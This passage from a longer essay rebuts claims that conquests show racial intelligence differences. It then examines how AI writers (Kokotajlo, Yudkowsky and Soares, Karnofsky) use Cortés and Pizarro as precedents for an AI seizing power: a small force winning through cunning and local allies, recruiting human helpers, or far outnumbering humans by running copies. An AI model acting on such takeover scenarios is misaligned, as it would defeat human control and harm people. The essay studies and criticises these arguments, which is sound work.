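The samples behind many of the figures are very poor. Later versions of the database took Angola's average from 19 people and Eritrea's from children in orphanages. In 2010 the Dutch methodologist Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues systematically searched for African test results and found an average of about 82, well above Lynn's 70. Wicherts told Retraction Watch, in *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, that Lynn had chosen his data unsystematically and in line with his expectations,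 and that the newer version, maintained by David Becker, inherited many of the same flaws. In *National IQs (Probably) Aren't Valid* (2025), the demographer Lyman Stone accepted that some disputes about Lynn's original book were out of date but still judged the estimates neither robust nor reliable.

Even an accurate average of 82 would not show an inherited deficit, because average scores have risen by more than that gap within a generation. Between 1952 and 1982 the average for Dutch conscripts on one reasoning test rose by about 20 points, too fast for genetic change to explain. By the standards of 1982, their fathers' generation had an IQ of about 80. James Flynn, the New Zealand political scientist who documented such gains in many countries, doubted that people had become so much more intelligent and thought they had become used to abstract problems. Researchers have also recorded large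 gains among children in rural Kenya. Scores have since slipped in some rich countries, and in Norway younger brothers scored lower than older brothers from the same families, which again suggests an environmental cause. Like the regional Army results, these changes show that the environment can produce a gap as large as the one in question, though they do not prove that it causes every gap between populations.

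National income is even weaker evidence of genetic differences. Lynn and Vanhanen gave North and South Korea almost the same IQ, although South Korea was already many times richer. They attributed such exceptions to the difference between market and planned economies. If institutions can make one half of a people that much richer than the other within 50 years, they might also account for much of the income gap between Britain and Nigeria.

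### Retractions, 2024–2026

Rebecca Sear, a psychology professor at Brunel University of London, has asked 18 journals to reconsider papers that used the database. By November 2025, two of them had each retracted a paper. *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* did so first. According to Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024), its editors cited obvious problems in the data and the harm of portraying whole regions as below normal intelligence. *Cross-Cultural Research* retracted a 2023 paper on 2 November 2025. Sear's list of studies that use the database had reached 174. The publisher Elsevier had been reviewing such papers in its own journals since December 2024 and said the review was nearly complete.

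Neither retracted paper was chiefly about race. One linked low national scores to infectious disease, an environmental cause, but bad data can't support that argument any more than they can support Lynn's. The *Proceedings* editors also weighed the potential for harm, which is a weaker ground for retraction than the errors because a harmful finding could still be correct.

Lynn, who died in 2023, was open about his politics. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Journals that published Richard Lynn's racist 'research' articles should retract them* quotes him recalling a speech in which he blamed non-European immigration for the decay of European civilisation. The magazine Aporia defends his work and argues that it isn't white supremacist, because he ranked East Asians above Europeans. Aporia also reports the retraction of a paper by the German psychologist Heiner Rindermann, and connects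 Elsevier's review with a change of editors at the journal *Intelligence* that led to mass resignations.

Aporia's point about East Asia weakens the inference from conquest to intelligence more than it weakens the case of Lynn's critics. If intelligence decided conquest and the Chinese were the more intelligent people, Britain should not have won the Opium Wars. Lynn suggested that East Asians were less original or more conformist, so he needed a second trait to preserve his explanation, as Kidd had with social efficiency.

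### Hart and Wade

Michael Hart, an American astrophysicist and white separatist, applied Lynn's figures to all of history in *Understanding Human History* (2007). He argued that people who left Africa for colder countries evolved higher intelligence, and that this explains who invented farming, who built empires and why northern peoples so often conquered southern ones. He also objected to Diamond that Africans south of the Sahara had cattle, iron and some contact with Eurasia, while the peoples of Mesoamerica had no large domestic animals and no outside help. Hart argued that Africa should therefore have been ahead by Diamond's reasoning, yet the Mesoamericans had writing, calendars and great cities, which he took as evidence that they were more intelligent.

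The comparison is a fair challenge to a simple version of Diamond's theory, but Hart understated what Africans had done. People in Nubia and Ethiopia had their own scripts, and West Africans built towns and large states. He also had to set aside important conditions such as the tsetse fly, which spreads a disease fatal to cattle and horses across much of tropical Africa. Two regions differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute the remaining gap to genes. His pattern of northern conquest also has large exceptions, including the Roman conquests of Gaul and Britain and the Arab armies' march north into Syria and Persia.

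Northern Europe was a problem for Hart, because its people had lived through cold winters for tens of thousands of years and still learned farming and writing from the south. He answered that the northern climate did not suit early crops. This is reasonable, but it explains the late start of Europeans by geography, as Diamond would, while Hart attributed the late start of Africans to heredity.

Nicholas Wade, a former science reporter for the *New York Times*, made a subtler case in *A Troublesome Inheritance* (2014). He argued that human evolution had continued until recently and had taken a different path on each continent. The first half of the book covers the genetics. In the second half, which he warned readers was speculative, he proposed that selection had changed social behaviour more than intelligence, making some populations more trusting, patient or peaceable, and that these small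 shifts had produced different institutions. He relied on the economist Gregory Clark, who had found from wills that wealthier English people left more surviving children in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Wade inferred that genes for thrift and hard work had spread through England.

Clark's wills show who had more children, but they cannot separate the effects of genes from those of the money, manners and schooling that parents also pass on. Nobody had found gene variants for trust or thrift that differed between continents in the way Wade's argument required. Like Kidd, Wade claimed that the racial advantage lay in character rather than intellect.

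In August 2014, more than 130 population geneticists, including some whose research Wade had described, wrote to the *New York Times Book Review*. They said that Wade had described their work incompletely and inaccurately, and that it did not support his guesses about evolution and national success. Wade replied that the letter was political and that it identified no specific errors. The letter was too short to argue the science in detail, so it proves little by itself. But its signers were the people best placed to judge whether their findings supported Wade, as he had claimed.

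### What genetic scores can compare

Since Wade's book, geneticists have found thousands of DNA variants associated with education and test performance, which they combine into a polygenic score. The score takes the number of copies a person carries of a particular version of each variant (zero, one or two), multiplies it by the variant's estimated effect, and adds up the results. In a 2022 study of about three million people of European ancestry, Aysu Okbay and colleagues built a score that predicted 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in years of schooling among Europeans. The score's average effect fell by almost half when they compared only members of the same family, which means that much of it reflects family background, choice of partner or other differences between households.

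Comparing the average scores of different races is unreliable. Most of the variants are only markers that tend to be inherited with the ones that affect schooling, and the pairing differs between populations. Researchers also identified the variants by studying Europeans, so they missed many that are common elsewhere. An earlier version of the score predicted less than 2 per cent of the variation in schooling among African Americans.

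Small errors in the estimated effects of genetic variants also add up. Suppose each estimate is wrong by 0.002 of a standard deviation per copy, because people who carry the variant also happen to live in slightly better-off places. If the variant is five percentage points more common in one population than in another, people in the first carry an average of 0.1 more copies, which adds a false difference of 0.0002. Over 1,000 such variants with errors in the same direction, the false gap is 0.2 of a standard deviation, or three IQ points. Something like this happened with height. Several studies reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans genetically taller than southern ones, but in 2019 two teams found that most of the signal disappeared when they used a more uniform sample from Britain.

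Another method compares people within one population. In 2019 Bryan Pesta of Cleveland State University and three co-authors reported that African Americans in Philadelphia with more European ancestry had higher test scores. But ancestry is also correlated with skin colour, family wealth and how other people treat a child, and the study's controls for these were crude. The university later dismissed Pesta, and in November 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against him, as Retraction Watch's report on Sear also describes. The court found that officials had reason for alarm at his handling of genomic data and his misleading statements to the National Institutes of Health, but it did not decide the scientific question. Pesta maintains that the university violated his academic freedom.

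Hereditarians have also taken encouragement from ancient DNA. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues at Harvard released an analysis of more than 8,000 people who lived in Europe and the Middle East over the past 14,000 years. They found that selection had acted on hundreds of places in the genome, and that variants now associated with higher test scores and more schooling had become more common. This weakens the old assumption that human evolution stopped long ago. However, tests and schools did not exist 8,000 years ago, so what selection favoured is unknown. The study also followed one region through time and did not compare it with Africa or the Americas.

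In November 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues reported that whole genomes from 347,630 people of European ancestry in Britain account for most of the heritability that family studies had found across 34 traits. Such results strengthen the evidence that genes contribute to differences between individuals, which few researchers dispute, but they don't show what causes differences between races. The biologist Richard Lewontin explained why in 1970. If a gardener sows mixed seed in two plots, one fertile and one poor, the differences in height within each plot may be entirely genetic, while the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

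No study up to 2026 has measured a genetic difference in intelligence between races, in either direction. Anyone who uses such a difference to explain a conquest is therefore assuming that the difference exists. The lack of a measured difference does not prove that every population has exactly the same average.

### Regions that rose and fell behind

McNeill's complaint about permanent conditions applies more strongly to a fixed racial ability than to geography. His example was Egypt, where the Nile flooded and farmers sowed in much the same way from the pharaohs until the twentieth century, while the country moved between long periods of power and of foreign rule. The population's ancestry also stayed mostly the same. Around 1000, a traveller looking for large cities, good hospitals and advanced mathematics would have gone to Baghdad, Cairo or Kaifeng, not London. If achievement measured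 inborn ability, the ranking of races would have changed several times, which contradicts the claim that racial ability is fixed.

A hereditarian can reply that ability stays the same but shows itself only when conditions allow. On this view, China in 1800 and Japan in 1853 both had the talent, but China was badly governed and Japan had closed itself to foreigners. That may be so, but then government and isolation explain why the two countries lagged, rather than heredity.

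Wade's alternative is that ability can change. In 52 years, or about two generations, Japan went from having no modern warships to destroying the Russian fleet. If this had required a rise of 15 IQ points, and parents pass on half of any advantage they have over the average, each generation of parents would have had to average 15 points above the population they came from. That is roughly what would happen if only the most intelligent 38 per cent of Japanese had children. Foreign ships and training are a far simpler explanation for Japan's victory.

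## Conquest and intelligence in arguments about AI, 2014–2026

Several writers on artificial intelligence have used the conquests to predict what might happen if people built a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Unlike Hart and Lynn, they do not claim that Europeans were born more intelligent than the peoples they defeated.

Racial theorists inferred superior intelligence from victory. People who expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity reason in the opposite direction, predicting victory from superior intelligence. But anyone who offers the fall of Mexico as proof that the more intelligent side wins has to assume that the Spaniards were more intelligent, which is what the racial theorists inferred from the conquest.

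Writers can also cite the conquests without making this assumption. They may use Cortés to show that a small force can overthrow a large state, whatever the cause, or tell the story only to help readers imagine an opponent they do not understand.

### Intelligence as the source of civilisation

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in a newspaper article that creating AI might be the last great event in human history. They wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence", a line that Cave quotes and disputes. An open letter with about 8,000 signatures repeated the line. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) had already attributed humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains.

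The four steps are much easier to defend for Bostrom's comparison, which was between humans and other animals. Psychologists can test chimpanzees and children on the same problems, so they don't have to infer intelligence from which species became dominant, and the difference between their brains is inherited. The third step is still not completely secure, because human dominance also depends on knowledge that people have accumulated and shared. A person who grew up alone could not make a steel knife. The comparison with chimpanzees also cannot explain why one people defeated another, since all peoples have human brains.

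Cave objects that the 2014 claim is true only if intelligence includes every human talent. Galton himself thought achievement took zeal and hard work as well as ability, and the psychologist Ian Deary lists creativity, wisdom and leadership among the things intelligence tests do not measure. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a similar objection to politics. It argues that if intelligence includes whatever wins power, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and that if it means skill with abstract problems, physicists should be running the world, which they are not. Hobson had made much the same complaint about "social efficiency".

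### Cave on the fear of superintelligence

Cave suggests that the old link between intellect and the right to rule helps to explain why people fear superintelligence, because people who absorbed it will naturally expect a more intelligent machine to enslave them. He points to H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), which makes the same connection with Martians. Wells compared their invasion to the British destruction of the Tasmanians. Bacteria eventually kill the Martians, even though they are more intelligent than humans.

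Cave also discusses the researcher Kate Crawford's remark that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are affluent white men. He thinks they have the most to lose, because claims of superior intelligence have long justified their position.

This is plausible, but Cave cites no survey showing that the fear is stronger among people who link intelligence with a right to rule. Some of his examples also have another explanation. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, the robots are factory-made workers who revolt against their owners. Slaveholders feared revolts by people they considered less intelligent, so an audience could fear the robots without believing that intelligence gives anyone a right to rule.

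Even if Cave is right about where the fear comes from, the fear may still be justified, and he does not claim otherwise. The same history could also make people complacent, since those who have always considered themselves the most intelligent may find it hard to imagine losing. His account is most useful against the argument that machines will rule because the more intelligent peoples have always ruled. That argument relies on the racial theorists' version of history, which historians have shown to be wrong.

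### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

The most detailed use of the conquests in arguments about AI is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, was answering colleagues who thought an AI could take over the world only if it became more powerful than everyone else combined. He based the essay on Wikipedia and warned readers that he was not a historian.

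He concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, little information at the start, and leaders who are fighting one another. Its technology and cunning need only be "better but not that much better" than its opponents'. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed, and he had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves. Afonso de Albuquerque, who took ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes faced enemies with more cannon than he had.

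Kokotajlo thought technology explained much of the Spaniards' success but not all of it. He asked readers to suppose that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left. He doubted they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He concluded that the Spaniards must also have had what he called strategic and diplomatic cunning. They knew when they could break their word and how to win allies, while the Inca court did not expect Pizarro to kidnap the emperor.

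Kokotajlo attributed this cunning to experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century raiding and building forts along the African coast. He rejected the idea that all three men were exceptional commanders, because that would put too much innate talent in one small region at one time. He therefore accepted the first step of the inference from conquest and part of the second, but rejected the third and fourth. In his account, the mental advantage was knowledge that other people could also acquire.

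Applying this to AI is difficult because no AI will have practised taking over the world. He suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits as an experience advantage". That may be true, but nothing in the conquests supports it, because they show at most what experience can do.

The thought experiment is also weak because, even if the 500 warriors had failed, nobody could tell whether a lack of cunning was to blame. Most would not have been immune to smallpox, no ships would have brought them reinforcements, and they could not have claimed to speak for a great king overseas. They would also have belonged to one of the local states, whose neighbours had reasons to distrust it.

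Something fairly close to the experiment happened in Hawaii. From 1790 the chief Kamehameha acquired European guns and a schooner, and two British sailors advised him. By 1810 he ruled the whole archipelago. The comparison is not exact, because he already had an army and a territory, but he used European weapons to conquer without needing a European commander.

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked convenient cases. He had predicted that a third such conqueror must exist, and had never heard of Albuquerque before that morning. This is only mild support, because anyone who searches for successful conquerors will find some. He also thought that the conquistadors had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528, and four of the about 300 men who marched inland with him survived. De Soto's invasion failed in the same region. The essay also says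 that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but he failed to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515.

### The argument over disease

Readers objected most strongly that the essay mentioned smallpox only in passing. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded an AI company, argued that disease had destroyed the American empires and that Spanish technology and strategy had mattered much less. If so, he said, the lesson for AI was about engineered pandemics rather than small forces with slightly better weapons.

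Kokotajlo replied that if a force could take over a region 10,000 times its size, and disease had removed 90 per cent of the defenders' strength, the figure would fall to 1,000, which he still found alarming. Barnett answered that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses and its fields go untended, and it may be unable to fight at all.

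Both used population losses over a whole century. The first epidemic in Mexico killed a much smaller share of the population, which Kokotajlo later put at about half. He proposed the Black Death as a test because it killed a comparable share of Europeans. He expected that it had not let small bands of outsiders seize their states. But Europe's neighbours were dying of the plague too, whereas most of the Spaniards in Mexico were immune to smallpox.

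The ratio of 10,000 to one is more misleading than either man's view of disease, because it leaves out the Spaniards' local allies. By the essay's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors attacked 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs in 1521. The ratio could have been anywhere from nearly four to one against the attackers to five to two in their favor. Kokotajlo can fairly answer that this doesn't explain how so few Spaniards ended up in charge of such a coalition. But gaining that control took decades and further epidemics, as well as whatever cunning Cortés had.

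Kokotajlo responded to the criticism by adding a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." The caveat was sound, but he later withdrew it, writing that he had read three giant history books and that his original claims were correct. When a reader asked which books, he named Charles Mann's *1493*, a history of the Portuguese whose title he had forgotten, and *The Conquest of Mexico and the Conquest of Peru*, apparently Prescott's two histories from the 1840s in one volume. Mann discusses the epidemics, but Prescott wrote a century before anyone used tribute records to estimate the population losses and decades before historians made much use of Nahuatl sources.

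Another reader challenged the claim that Spanish technology was only slightly better, quoting the military historian Bret Devereaux, who thinks that Native American armies were thousands of years behind Old World armies in technology. On this view, any one of horses, metal weapons, ocean-going ships or disease would have given the invaders an advantage, probably an overwhelming one, and a Roman legion would have been about as successful if it could have crossed the Atlantic. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo attributed the Spaniards' success mostly to technology but denied that their advantage was "god-like", since they mostly fought with swords and their guns took two minutes to reload. Steel and horses were ancient in Europe but could still be decisive in Peru. If they were, the American cases do not show that a small technological lead is enough for conquest.

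In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo also wrote down what he expected further reading to show. He was 80 per cent confident that the Aztecs knew less about Spanish weapons and tactics than the Spaniards knew about theirs. He was 65 per cent confident that the Aztecs were worse at diplomacy, for example because prophecies distracted them. The prophecies come from the legend that Gillespie and Townsend traced to the years after the conquest. His guess about information has better support, and in the discussion of his essay he added the example of Japan. Dutch traders had warned the Japanese government about the American fleet that arrived in 1853, so the fleet did not surprise Japanese officials as the Spaniards had surprised Atahualpa. Kokotajlo admitted that Japan's unity might have mattered more, but neither explanation requires the Japanese to have been more intelligent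 than the Incas.

### The Aztec warrior on the shore

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the conquest of Mexico as a parable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The chapter "We'd Lose" begins with an Aztec warrior who watches the first Spanish ship approach. His friend is sure that the Aztecs can beat the few men who would fit on board, and demands to know exactly how the strangers could win. The warrior suggests that they might have a stick that kills people when pointed at them, and the friend dismisses this as fantasy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence even if they cannot say how, because it would use methods that they did not know were possible.

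As an illustration, this needs only the first of the four steps. The Spaniards' weapons give them an advantage that the Aztecs fail to foresee. But Yudkowsky and Soares also make a claim about history, that defeat by unimagined technology is what "has usually happened when groups with different levels of technological capabilities meet".

The parable exaggerates the role of guns, since the Spaniards had few of them. Smallpox would be a better example of a disaster that nobody foresaw, but the Spaniards neither designed nor understood it, so it would support the warning about surprises without connecting them to intelligence. The story also depends on its setting. The confident friend would have been right near Canton in 1521, when a Chinese fleet defeated foreigners who had large ships and cannon.

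Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, found the book's parables enjoyable but unpersuasive, because a writer can twist a story to prove almost anything. He quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who called them "a poor substitute for arguments". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) likewise accused the book of relying on vague theory, parables and analogies. This is a fair criticism of the Aztec story, but the chapter also uses evidence from computing and biology that does not depend on any conquest.

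### Precedents and lessons

An essay that appeared online in January 2026 comes closer to the old inference. Its author, who wrote it with extensive help from an AI, lists thirteen ways in which a superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with historical precedents, including Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the British in Australia and the division of Africa. The essay attributes Pizarro's success to coordination and ruthlessness, and also mentions the Inca civil war and disease. Yet it concludes that a small system with superior cognition could win by seizing a few levers of power. It gives no evidence for treating coordination and ruthlessness as superior cognition, which is the second step of the inference. It does not take the fourth step, since it does not discuss race or heredity.

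Other precedents on the list count against that conclusion. Like the European weeds in Wallace's comparison, the rabbits that overran Australia and the brown tree snakes that overran Guam were not more intelligent than everything they displaced. The Manchus took Beijing in 1644 with the help of a local ally, a Ming general who let their army through the Great Wall. And since nearly all the examples are successes, they cannot show how often such attempts fail.

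The grantmaker Claire Zabel uses the conquests more cautiously in *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, where she considers what the weaker side could have done. Moctezuma did not know who the Spaniards were, how many would follow or how their weapons worked, and she finds it hard to name his best choice even with centuries of hindsight. She compares the Māori with Aboriginal Australians, who lost even more of their land and legal standing. The Māori had adopted muskets, built strong fortifications and had chiefs who could negotiate a treaty. She infers that the weaker side does better if it quickly learns the stronger side's technology, stays united and can inflict heavy losses in a war. Her main reading on Mexico was a novel, and she warns that AI differs from these cases in important ways. But her lessons agree fairly well with historians' work, and none depends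 on one people being more intelligent than another.

### Which arguments the history supports

Historians have undermined the claim that the conquests prove intelligence decides contests. Disease, steel, ships and local armies explain the results without any difference in intelligence. A writer who cites Cortés as proof repeats the second step of the inference, and usually the third, even if he never mentions race.

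The claim that a small force can win is better supported. A few hundred outsiders did begin the conquests of Mexico and Peru, but they depended on local soldiers and on disasters they had not planned. Kokotajlo accepts that allies are important. He suggests picturing a war between two groups of humans, one of them advised by AIs that gradually take charge, rather than a war between humans and robots. That is much closer to the New Conquest History than to the legend of Cortés.

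Yudkowsky and Soares offer some direct evidence on whether an AI could find such allies today. The investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to an AI that posted on social media under the name Truth Terminal. The account attracted about 250,000 followers, and at one point its cryptocurrency was worth about $51 million on paper. People were willing to give the AI money, but it did not win this support alone, because a human developer managed the account.

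Some arguments that AI could defeat humanity do not rely on superior intelligence or on a small force beating a larger one. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes only that AIs can do research and make plans about as well as humans. He argues that they could win by numbers, because the computers used to train one such system could then run several hundred million copies of it. The conquistadors are not a precedent for this, because they were outnumbered.

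### Measured ability and larger gaps

Galton and Wallace had no measure of a people's intelligence apart from the success they wanted to explain, whereas researchers can test an AI before it has defeated anyone. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on hard science questions, and that two years later the best outscored experts with doctorates. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2008 critics doubted whether even a superintelligence could quickly work out how proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts most protein structures, and biologists can check its answers against structures measured in the laboratory.

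Tests can mislead, as the Army's did when they asked recruits about Crisco. A model's training data may have included similar questions, and a high score in chemistry does not prove that the model could hold an alliance together. But researchers can also test persuasion, planning and computer hacking, and they can write new questions. Heredity causes no difficulty, because a developer can copy a model exactly. Researchers can therefore measure whether the AI has a mental advantage and how general it is, instead of guessing, though these measurements do not by themselves show that the advantage would decide a war.

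The role of germs and allies in defeating the Aztecs also does not show that intelligence hardly matters. If the two sides were about equally intelligent, something else had to decide the outcome, but a large difference in intelligence could still matter.

Chess ratings show the effect of a larger gap. Under the usual formula, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's can expect to score a share of the points equal to

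1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

When D is zero, each player expects half the points, and small things such as who moves first help decide the game. When D is 400, the stronger player expects 91 per cent of the points, and when it is 800, 99 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the chess program Stockfish. Nobody can predict its moves, but it is easy to predict that it will beat a human. They have in mind a gap far larger than any between human groups. A machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would do a thousand years of thinking in little more than a month.

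But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas a superintelligence might start with no soldiers, factories or land. A grandmaster can beat a program that starts without its queen. Kokotajlo hoped the conquests would show how far greater intelligence can make up for such a shortage, but they cannot, because the Spaniards are not known to have been more intelligent than the people they conquered.
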